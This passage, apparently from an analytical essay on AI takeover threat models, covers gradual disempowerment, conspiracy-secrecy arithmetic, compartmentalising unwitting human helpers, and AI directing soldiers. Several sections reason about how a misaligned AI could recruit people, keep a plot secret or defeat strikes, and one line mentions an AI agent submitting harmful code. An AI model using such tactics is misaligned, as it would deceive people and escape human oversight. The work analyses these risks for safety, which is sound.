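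The third step has the least evidence behind it. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, grieving users demanded it back, which shows that people will defend a system they have grown attached to. But the company still limited access to it, and an online protest is much smaller and less organized than a movement with its own economy. The effects of a chatbot conversation fade, but a movement's would last longer because its members would keep reminding one another what they believed.

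The cocoon also depends on timing. An AI has a reason to spend years winning supporters only if it can already sway millions of people but still can't seize infrastructure safely. If AI abilities advance quickly, that period may be very short. If many rival AIs exist, one of them may find a faster route. However, gifted human leaders have changed the beliefs of whole nations without being able to take over their infrastructure single-handedly, so it is possible to have the first ability without the second. How long AI systems would remain in that position is unknown, which makes the mass-following version more speculative than the alliance with a ruler.

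### Institutions carry out AI decisions without a plan

People could also lose control without any plot against them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy and content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

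A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and can pay for it because he or she earns wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and the economy would respond less to what they wanted. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have little incentive to represent its citizens.

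In one hypothetical case, a benefits office buys an AI system that recommends whether to grant each claim. At first, an official studies 20 recommendations a day and overturns some of them. The system proves reliable, so the office raises her quota to 400, which leaves her 72 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. She now signs whatever the system recommends. When she retires, the office has no trained successor, because young people saw no point in learning a job they expected a machine to do soon. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Years later, a minister wants the office to treat disabled claimants differently and discovers that nobody there understands how it decides claims.

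The AI in this example only has to be cheaper than the official and accurate enough to trust. It has no goal of its own and deceives nobody. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same process, in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, they become less able to use it. Eventually, people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and standing to contest the machines' decisions.

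People may be instruments for only part of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with chatbots can disempower their users, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before competing with autonomous agents. In the early years, a person would often carry out or present the AI's decision, as the benefits official did. Later, the office could drop the person. The study also cautions that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily disempowering, since that depends on whether doing so distorts a person's values, actions or view of reality.

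Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich. Oppressive governments of the past relied on human labour and tended to collapse if they neglected people's basic needs for too long, a weakness that an automated state would not have.

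The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people could never reverse the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. At the benefits office, people have lost their influence, but the minister could still recover it by hiring experts, accepting two years of slow decisions and training new officials.

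*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep the jobs and skills that give them influence, and institutions would have time to adapt.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the first of these objections by arguing that recovery is harder than it looks, because each part of society affects the others. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. A minister who could repair one office in two years could not necessarily repair every office at once, against the wishes of the firms that supplied them. These obstacles make reversal difficult and expensive, but not necessarily impossible. The objection about uninterrupted progress also remains, though AI would not have to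 improve forever to do most office work.

### How the four models compare

The following estimates are rough, since there are no real cases to measure.

| Model | Speed | People needed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack led by a misaligned AI | Months or more to prepare; hours to months to do the damage | Dozens or more, mostly unaware | Deaths are permanent, but survivors may regain control |
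| Coup led by a person | Perhaps years to prepare; about a day to carry out | A few plotters, plus soldiers and officials who obey | Possible while the new regime still needs people |
| Alliance with a ruler or movement | Years | One ruler and his state, or millions of supporters | Possible until the AI can do without its allies |
| Gradual handover | Years to decades | Almost everyone at first, then fewer and fewer | Easy for each early decision; very hard once skills and bargaining power are gone |

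A slow process gives people more time to respond, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so. After a coup, everybody would know by the next morning that something had gone wrong. In the benefits office, however, raising the quota from 20 claims to 400 would look like good management, and the official's retirement would not make the news.

One model can also lead to another. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how a company might unintentionally gain power over a government that has come to depend on the company's AI for critical operations. A chief executive who had never planned a coup might then be able to carry one out. A misaligned AI in the same position would need far fewer recruits than one starting from nothing, because officials would already be carrying out its instructions.

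Whether people can reverse a takeover depends largely on whether whoever holds power still needs human labour. Workers can strike if a coup leader relies on them to run the power stations, and they could do the same if an AI relied on them. A strike would be much harder to organise if the AI controlled the workers' communications and could tell each of them that the others had gone back to work. Once robots could run the power stations, a strike would achieve nothing.

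## Would the human helpers expose or refuse the plan?

The best reason to doubt that an AI could cause a catastrophe through people is that people are unreliable. They gossip, lose their nerve, accept better offers and make mistakes. One version of this objection, which the philosophy paper *Can You Keep a Secret?* calls "the argument from loose lips", is that a large plot could not stay secret because somebody would talk.

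Refusing to help is different from exposing the plan. If a gig worker turns down a suspicious job, the AI loses an hour and posts it again, but if she also convinces the police that something is wrong, she may end the plan. In July 2026 a software maintainer refused to approve an AI agent's harmful code, but odd network traffic, not the maintainer, alerted the agent's operators.

### The arithmetic of a secret

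Suppose a plan has n helpers and each has the same probability p of exposing it, whatever the others do. Each helper keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Helpers | Chance of secrecy if p = 1% | Chance of secrecy if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

At 1%, the plan is more likely than not to come out once it has 69 helpers. At 0.1%, that takes 693.

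An AI that hires spare workers in case some fail therefore also raises the risk that someone exposes the plan. In the earlier example of an attack with 20 essential jobs, hiring two people for each job raised the chance that all the work got done from 12% to 82%. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, doubling the workforce lowers the chance of secrecy from 82% to 67%. The chance that the plan both works and stays secret still rises, from about 10% to 55%. Spare workers would lower that combined chance only if each person's chance of exposing the plan were above about 9%.

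### What three scandals suggest about p

Nobody has data on how often people expose an AI's plans. The best-known attempt to estimate p for human plots is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. His p is the chance that one conspirator gives the secret away in one year, on purpose or by accident. The chance L that a plot with N conspirators has come out after t years is

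L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. Grimes uses it as the average number of fatal leaks per year. For small groups, the result is almost the same as that of the simple model with p multiplied by the number of years.

Grimes worked backwards from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was.

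| Scandal | People | Years to exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | about 1 in 240,000 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | about 1 in 240,000 |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | about 1 in 4,100 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a plot that must keep its risk of exposure below 5% can have only about 2,500 members if it lasts five years, and 125 if it lasts a century. A hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within four years.

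Grimes's paper argues against enormous conspiracies, but its estimates suggest that a small one could stay secret. With 40 helpers and a year-long plan, the chance of exposure is about 1% at the FBI rate and about 1 in 6,000 at the lowest rate.

These rates may be far too low, because Grimes deliberately counted everyone who might have known. For PRISM he counted the agency's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If he had counted only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the FBI scandal, instead of 500 forensic staff, the rate would have been 0.44% a year, and the 40-person plot would have about a 15% chance of exposure.

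But the rates could also be too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could only study plots that were exposed, and nobody knows how many stayed secret. Grimes accepts that this could bias his estimate but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset it. Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals.

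The formula in the original paper was also wrong, because it allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula and left the results for a constant number of conspirators unchanged. A more serious objection, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), is that the values fed into the model were "completely unsupportable". A new formula can't fix that problem, so Grimes's rates are best treated as illustrations.

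His model also fits an AI's plot badly because it counts only people who know about the deception. A human conspiracy always has at least one such person, but if only the AI knows the plan, N is zero and the formula puts the chance of exposure at zero. A helper who knew nothing of the plan could still notice something odd and report it.

### When a report changes nothing

Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, but two of his own cases are evidence against this. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. The surveillance became an acknowledged fact only when Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee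 study before he succeeded in 1972, and another group sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers without result.

All these people knew what they were objecting to, but a tasker might know only that a stranger paid him £20 to photograph a loading bay. If he tells the police, they will probably thank him and do nothing, unless they have also heard from someone the same client paid to rent a van. The simple model can account for this with a lower p. If each of 500 helpers has a 1% chance of reporting, but only one report in ten exposes the plan, the effective p is 0.1%, and the plan's chance of survival rises from 0.7% to 61%.

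The assumption that helpers act independently also fails, generally to the plotter's advantage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI's cover story is perfect, so nobody suspects anything, and a 50% chance that a flaw in it gives each helper a 2% chance of exposing the plan. Each helper's average chance of exposing the plan is still 1%. But with 500 helpers, the chance of secrecy is about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on whether the story has the flaw. Adding helpers raises the chance of exposure much less when they are all told the same story.

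Suspicion can also spread, because real helpers talk to each other and read the news. A single article about strange jobs might prompt dozens of them to come forward at once, and an investigator who would have ignored one report could then see the pattern. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the corrected model to claims about the pandemic, does not account for this. It treats leaks as "memoryless", meaning that a year without a leak does not change the chance of one in the next year.

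An AI may not need secrecy for long. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that a conspiracy can succeed and be exposed afterwards. If soldiers learn that their orders were false the day after carrying them out, it is too late for them to stop the plot. Secrecy matters much more for a hidden data centre, because the authorities could still shut it down if they found it after ten years.

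### Telling each helper very little

Compartmentalisation makes a plan harder to expose because helpers have less reason to be suspicious, and a helper who does talk has less to reveal. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided operations to limit the damage from any one leak.

Even a very large project can hide its purpose from most of its workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and most of them learned what they had been working on only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted the machines that enriched uranium without being told what the machines were for. The project did have leaks. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, but the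 Soviet government had its own reasons to keep quiet.

An AI hiring strangers anonymously online would lack most of what made this possible at Oak Ridge, where workers knew that their employer was the government, believed in the war effort and worked behind guarded fences. The precedent is more worrying if the AI has the authority of a state or a large company behind it.

Secrecy also caused dangerous mistakes. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the project, later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. The army had not told them enough to recognise the danger, and it had to relax its secrecy so that he could explain. An AI running a secret laboratory would also have to choose between telling its staff what they were handling and risking an accident that would bring emergency services to the site.

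An AI could in some ways manage a plan divided among many helpers better than a human plotter could. A person running 500 helpers needs lieutenants, each of whom knows a large part of the plan and could betray it, whereas an AI could instruct all 500 itself. But it would probably instruct them in writing and pay them electronically, leaving records that investigators could compare.

Outsiders can find such records even if every helper stays silent. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts how COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against political groups, came to light after activists stole evidence from an FBI field office. Grimes's model leaves out exposure by outsiders.

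### People who can say no

A helper who understands an order can stop it by refusing. Forethought worries that AI could remove this check on illegitimate power by doing the work of the people who might refuse, and Anthropic expresses the same worry in its published guidance for Claude.

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, describes refusal as one of many "implicit guardrails" that laws do not mention. Employees can quit or tell a journalist, and talented people can decline to work for a cause they despise. A tyrant also has to choose his henchmen for loyalty, which often means doing without the most capable people. Fisher thinks a fully automated army or company would have none of these restraints unless its designers built in replacements. In the simple model, full automation sets n to zero, so the probability that no helper gives the plan away is (1 − p)⁰, or 1.

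The argument is sound, but Fisher overstates how reliably people refuse. His most famous example is Stanislav Petrov, whom he credits with refusing to launch nuclear weapons in 1983. Petrov was a Soviet duty officer whose job was to report warnings of attack. He correctly judged that a machine's warning was a false alarm, but he did not disobey an order to fire. Fisher also writes that soldiers will rarely fire on civilians, but at Amritsar in 1919, troops shot hundreds of people in an unarmed crowd because an officer told them to.

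Refusal works best when many people refuse at once or when a replacement is hard to find. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In the Saturday Night Massacre, two officials refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the next official in line did it the same evening. The public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, whereas a gig worker who turns down an errand causes no such outcry.

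Anthropic wants Claude to provide some of the restraint that is lost when AI replaces human helpers. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this works, a leader who replaces his officials with Claude still won't get its help in seizing power.

But a thousand copies of one model are a poor substitute for a thousand officials, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of them. Officials have different upbringings and loyalties, so an argument that wins over one may not win over the next. An AI could also contribute to a disaster unknowingly. Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude, whose absolute prohibitions apply mainly when it knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is helping with something forbidden. Nor would such prohibitions help against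 a misaligned AI, which might not object to a plan it had made itself.

### Which helpers would talk?

Paid and aware instruments are probably the most likely to expose a plan to do serious harm. They know enough for a report to be useful, they owe the client nothing, and a reward or an offer of immunity could easily be worth more than their fee. They have much less reason to report petty fraud, since they would be admitting to a crime for no gain.

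Coerced helpers have the strongest motive to escape, but the threat that makes them work also keeps them quiet. They are likely to talk once someone can protect them from it. An AI that relies on blackmail could therefore be exposed by any friend, lawyer or police officer its victim confides in.

People whom an AI has persuaded to help are unlikely to expose the plan while they still believe in the cause. Jaswant Singh Chail told almost nobody but his chatbot what he was planning. But helpers can stop believing, and those who do could reveal what they know, which may be a great deal.

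Subordinates usually obey, and those who object often complain to their superiors first. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failings, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. Subordinates who go public can do enormous damage because they have documents and know who is in charge. People who worked in or for the institution involved exposed all three scandals that Grimes studied.

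Unwitting helpers are the least likely to expose a plan. They have no loyalty to the AI and may talk freely about the job, but little in it would alarm anyone. Their accounts are mainly useful to an investigator when someone collects many of them and notices that they fit together.

An AI's reliance on people is therefore the best safeguard when they understand what they are doing, but it is most dangerous when they do not. A cautious AI would try to let as few people as possible understand the plan. Many of the jobs that require such understanding, such as planning, analysis and legal work, are desk jobs, which AI can take over much sooner than the work of couriers and electricians. The helpers best placed to object could be gone while an AI still needed thousands of others for physical work.

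## Could an AI end up commanding soldiers?

Soldiers would be unusually useful to an AI because they carry weapons, obey quickly and often act without knowing the whole plan. An AI could direct them without holding a rank. It could choose the targets and routes while a human officer remained the official commander and approved whatever it proposed, perhaps believing throughout that the AI was working for him.

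### Centaurs and minotaurs

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which humans direct machines. (The centaur of Greek myth has a man's head and chest on a horse's body.) He expects these teams to outperform people or machines fighting alone in most cases, because machines take in more data and react faster, while people handle surprises better and can make moral judgements. One of his examples is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Radar and a computer aim it, and it could fire on its own, but the military requires an operator to authorise each engagement so that the gun doesn't hit friendly forces.

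Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, reply that in many future teams an AI will direct the humans. (A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body.) Their argument has four steps:

1. AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work, so armies can replace an officer's thinking sooner than a soldier's hands.
2. New weapons speed up combat and leave people less time to decide, which favours handing decisions to machines.
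3. Soldiers come to treat advice that is usually right as an order.
4. Teams led by machines therefore defeat teams led by people, and armies that want to win adopt them.

Like the dependence argument, this one starts from the physical limits of robots. Somebody has to load guns, dig defences, clear buildings and service ships' engines. Robots do such jobs badly, especially in mud, snow or rubble, but software can already combine images from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to find and rank targets. Sparrow and Henschke think other writers overlooked this difference because the best-known military robots are drones, which rarely have to handle objects or avoid obstacles in open sky.

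Their main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Software decides what to ship and tells each worker, through a handheld device, what to fetch and from where. It also chooses where to store goods so that they can be collected quickly, and workers could not find them without it. A worker who wanted to overrule the software would first need information that only the software has. A platoon whose picture of the battlefield came mainly from a screen would be in the same position. Unlike Amazon workers, though, soldiers may go to prison if they quit.

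AI has become much better at mental work since 2023. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that models then had an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes, and now have the same chance with tasks that take more than 16 hours. Their results are very uneven, however. Nichols notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander would find it hard to know when to trust a human staff officer with that record.

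The case for speed is clearest in assigning targets. Suppose an artillery unit has 12 guns and 40 targets, some of them moving, and each gun can reach only some of the targets. A computer can match guns to targets in seconds and do it again whenever something moves. A staff that checked every match would fire later than an enemy that didn't. People still carry and load the shells, but the computer chooses which target each gun fires at. Sparrow and Henschke count this as minotaur warfighting and cite reports that Ukraine's army took steps towards it in 2022.

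Speed matters much less for other decisions. An army may take weeks to capture a town, and its commander can usually spend an hour deciding whether to attack. Armies that need speed could therefore let machines make thousands of small decisions without putting one in charge of a campaign. Sparrow and Henschke imagine an AI general but accept that it is not yet feasible. AI systems become good at wargames by playing them repeatedly, but military simulations do not yet represent real weapons, units and terrain accurately enough for those skills to carry over to real war.

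### When does advice become an order?

In 2022 the US Army asked companies how AI could improve a headset it was developing to display tactical information in front of infantry soldiers' eyes. The army was interested in software that could detect targets, predict tactics and help plan missions, as well as a "digital battlefield assistant". Although these tools would formally only give advice, Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to rarely contradict it, partly because of automation bias and partly because the machine can draw on sensor data that the soldier can't see. They argue that such advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

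Soldiers could face strong pressure to defer to an AI. Suppose a headset labels vehicles as hostile or harmless and is right 98% of the time, while a sergeant judging by eye is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 vehicles, they would disagree about 116. The headset would be right about 98 of those and the sergeant about 18. The sergeant would make 100 mistakes if he always trusted his own eyes, but only 20 if he always followed the headset. He would soon learn to defer to it, and his superiors would want him to.

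Now suppose the enemy starts disguising its vehicles, so that the headset is right only half the time while the sergeant is still right 90% of the time. They disagree on 500 of every 1,000 vehicles, and he is right on 450 of those. He should realize something is wrong when disagreements jump from about 12% to 50%, but he will notice the jump only if he still forms his own opinion before he looks at the label.

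Research on automation bias supports the claim that people defer too much. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls it one of the best-documented biases in how people use machines, and cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that it grows stronger under pressure and stress. Soldiers in combat have plenty of both. Still, the military record is mixed:

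- In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and its operators accepted the mistake.
- In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite error. The ship's system correctly recorded that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but officers believed that it was diving towards them. They shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.
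- In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, correctly disbelieved a computer's warning of a nuclear attack.

People under stress don't always follow the machine. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and kept believing one was coming even though their own instruments indicated otherwise.

Armed forces sometimes order their people to defer to machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but watch closely. Kahn argues that a person can be responsible for a machine without operating it. The case also shows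 how a good safety record can turn deference into a formal rule, as Sparrow and Henschke predict. But the computer flies the plane for only a few seconds, and it gives the pilot no orders about where to go or whom to attack.

Accepting a machine's label for a vehicle is also very different from crossing a minefield on a machine's order. Accepting the label saves a soldier effort, whereas obeying the order could kill him, so evidence about the first is weak evidence about the second. However, soldiers might carry out an AI's instructions without knowing it. If a lieutenant reads a route off her screen and gives it as her own order, her platoon is obeying her. Only the lieutenant has to defer to the AI, and she does so by accepting a recommendation, much as automation-bias research describes.

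Staff officers may be even more likely to defer than soldiers in the field. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College describe "minotaur drift", in which people gradually give authority to a machine they were supposed to oversee. They quote a division's operations officer who finds it easier "to edit than create" when a headquarters is short of staff or experience. They also cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which generative AI shifted people's effort from solving problems towards checking and combining the AI's answers. The survey covered civilian office work, so it is weak evidence about headquarters under fire.

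Barry and Wilcox's military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that supplied an almost endless list of targets in Gaza. They argue that people were supposed to oversee it carefully but used it to avoid making decisions themselves, and that this probably increased the violence. Israel's military has disputed accounts in which a machine chooses its targets. Barry and Wilcox think division and corps headquarters face the greatest risk, because their staffs must respond to the fighting and plan creatively at the same time. Staff many miles away also know the battle mostly through reports and screens, so it is harder for them to notice that instructions make no sense than for a squad, which can often see this for itself.

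### Is it wrong for a machine to command people?

Sparrow and Henschke think there are strong moral reasons to use minotaur teams. Faster and better-informed decisions would prevent some deaths from friendly fire and give the enemy fewer chances to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary danger, and a country fighting for a just cause has good reason to want the most effective army possible.

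One objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never solely as means. A human commander can respect a soldier's free will even while sending him into danger. It is hard to see how a machine could do the same, so it might only ever be using him. This objection would remain even if minotaur teams won battles with fewer casualties, which would ease the separate worry that an AI general would waste lives.

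A second objection draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if whoever holds that power treats them well. Laws can be compatible with freedom because citizens deliberate about them and can demand reasons for them. A machine's power over people seems arbitrary because a machine cannot exchange reasons with them.

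Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but find it hard to state them without also condemning human commanders. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and a general may have to send them to their deaths for reasons unrelated to the soldiers' own interests. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with giving machines this power, because it seems to express the idea that machines are better or more important than people.

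The comparison with human commanders is less persuasive on two points. A recruit who agreed to obey human officers has not obviously agreed to obey software. And even a harsh general has to answer for his orders to a court or a parliament, which makes his power less arbitrary than it seems to his soldiers. A language model can now give a soldier reasons for an order, but those may not be the reasons that produced it. The best reply is probably that a human further up the chain of command could answer for the machine's orders. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to settle responsibility in roughly this way.

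They also warn that people who reject machine command may find they have to reject autonomous weapons too. If it is wrong for a machine to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be right for a machine to kill them. A defender of autonomous weapons might answer that an army owes more to its own soldiers than to the enemy, but would still have to explain why taking orders from a machine is a worse wrong than being killed by one.

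### Where does the team end?

Scharre argues that humans should stay in charge because AI still makes poor decisions in complex and unexpected situations, and because war often calls for moral judgement. Sparrow and Henschke reply that some situations make the decision easy. If every tank in an area belongs to the enemy, the machine only has to recognise a tank. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of battle. A submarine hunt in mid-ocean requires much less moral judgement than a fight in a crowded city.

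The two sides also use different standards for who is in charge. Scharre seems willing to call a team a centaur even when the human is a distant supervisor who can step in. Sparrow and Henschke judge by what the human is likely to do. They suspect C-RAM, Scharre's own example, is already a minotaur, because an operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to contradict it.

They concede, however, that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. An AI that leads a squad makes the squad a minotaur, but if a human captain commands the AI, the company as a whole is a centaur. Even if an AI general ran the entire army, civilian leaders would presumably set its war aims. Conversely, an "autonomous" drone becomes part of a minotaur if one counts the people who load and repair it as the body.

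A human on the team does not necessarily control it. Bode argues that a person who approves a decision at the end of the process may be "ornamental", because the people who chose and prepared the system's data have already shaped the decision. She describes agency as distributed between people and machines, with some tasks leaving more room for human choice than others. On this view, a captain who sets the AI's objective but cannot tell how the AI is pursuing it has only part of the control her rank implies.

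One proposal from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University sets the level of human control task by task. Under its model of "synthesized command", AI would have more freedom to combine and classify intelligence, but a person would have to evaluate and approve each choice of target and each attack. This is clearer than a general promise to keep humans in charge. But the person would be relying on intelligence that the AI had already sorted, so the AI would still influence the choice of target.

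### AI in command systems in 2026

By March 2026, every American combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or major function) was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission-control platform. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to give Maven stable long-term funding. Ordinary staff have also taken up AI quickly. The Pentagon's general-purpose service, GenAI.mil, reached 1.5 million users within six months, according to Nichols.

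American forces used several AI tools to manage data during their strikes on Iran that spring. They hit more than 2,000 targets in about a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day. People could still have checked each target at that rate. If twenty teams worked at once, each would have had nearly half an hour per target, and staff may have chosen many of the targets before the war began.

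Others doubt that human checks can keep up. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's published doctrine does not say what standard a commander should have to meet when an AI has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds.

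The American military has begun to plan for a larger role for AI. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. The human would then monitor the AI's actions and might stop them. The chapter also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the chapter's account of a possible future.

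The checks on these systems are uneven. In October the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

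The largest American reorganisation formally follows the centaur model, in which humans command machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027. Whether humans command in practice will depend on how much of the planning the commander's staff leave to software.

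Nichols wants the military to treat AI agents as full subordinates. He proposes trial units in which ten people, including a lawyer and a technical officer, would direct agents that did everything else, starting with intelligence and cyber operations. The human commander would be responsible for all of the unit's work, including tasks that agents assigned to one another. Nichols would not yet let such units use physical force, and he is especially wary of promoting a robot to corporal, as a British officer has suggested. He also claims that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts, but his article gives little detail about the tests.

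### Directive 3000.09 and the June 2026 memorandum

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that people exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires controls that, as quoted in CNAS (2023), are easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. A minotaur team, in which an AI directs people, could satisfy these rules because the AI could direct them through very clear instructions on a screen.

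Another, more basic gap is that the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, as Nichols points out. An AI that plans a platoon's route or assigns infantry to attack a building does not fire a weapon itself. The policy could therefore govern a small armed drone closely while leaving out software that directs thousands of armed people.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's new title) 90 days to update the directive to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and ...". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control flow towards a lawful objective. It also keeps commanders and agency heads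 accountable for how their people use AI.

Read literally, the word "individuals" means that an AI cannot be part of the American chain of command, so nobody could formally put one in charge of a platoon. But a human in the chain could still approve everything an AI proposes. Respecting the chain of command could mean only that the system sends its plans to the right officer for a signature.

Trump also ordered agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff without delay. Minotaur drift is more likely as a result, because more officers will have a system to defer to. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. This works only if commanders can tell when the AI is wrong.

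The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to express concern about a rushed revision and ask what would protect troops and allies if the changes shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could use their own judgement. In July, another commentator argued in Just Security that the directive needed tighter definitions, because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Those terms describe how much a weapon does without a person, and do not cover how much a person does on a machine's instructions.

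A provision in a House defence bill comes closer to covering minotaur teams. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, and it specifically mentions operational planning and target development. The provision would therefore apply to the AI's advice even if one person gave the order and another fired the weapon.

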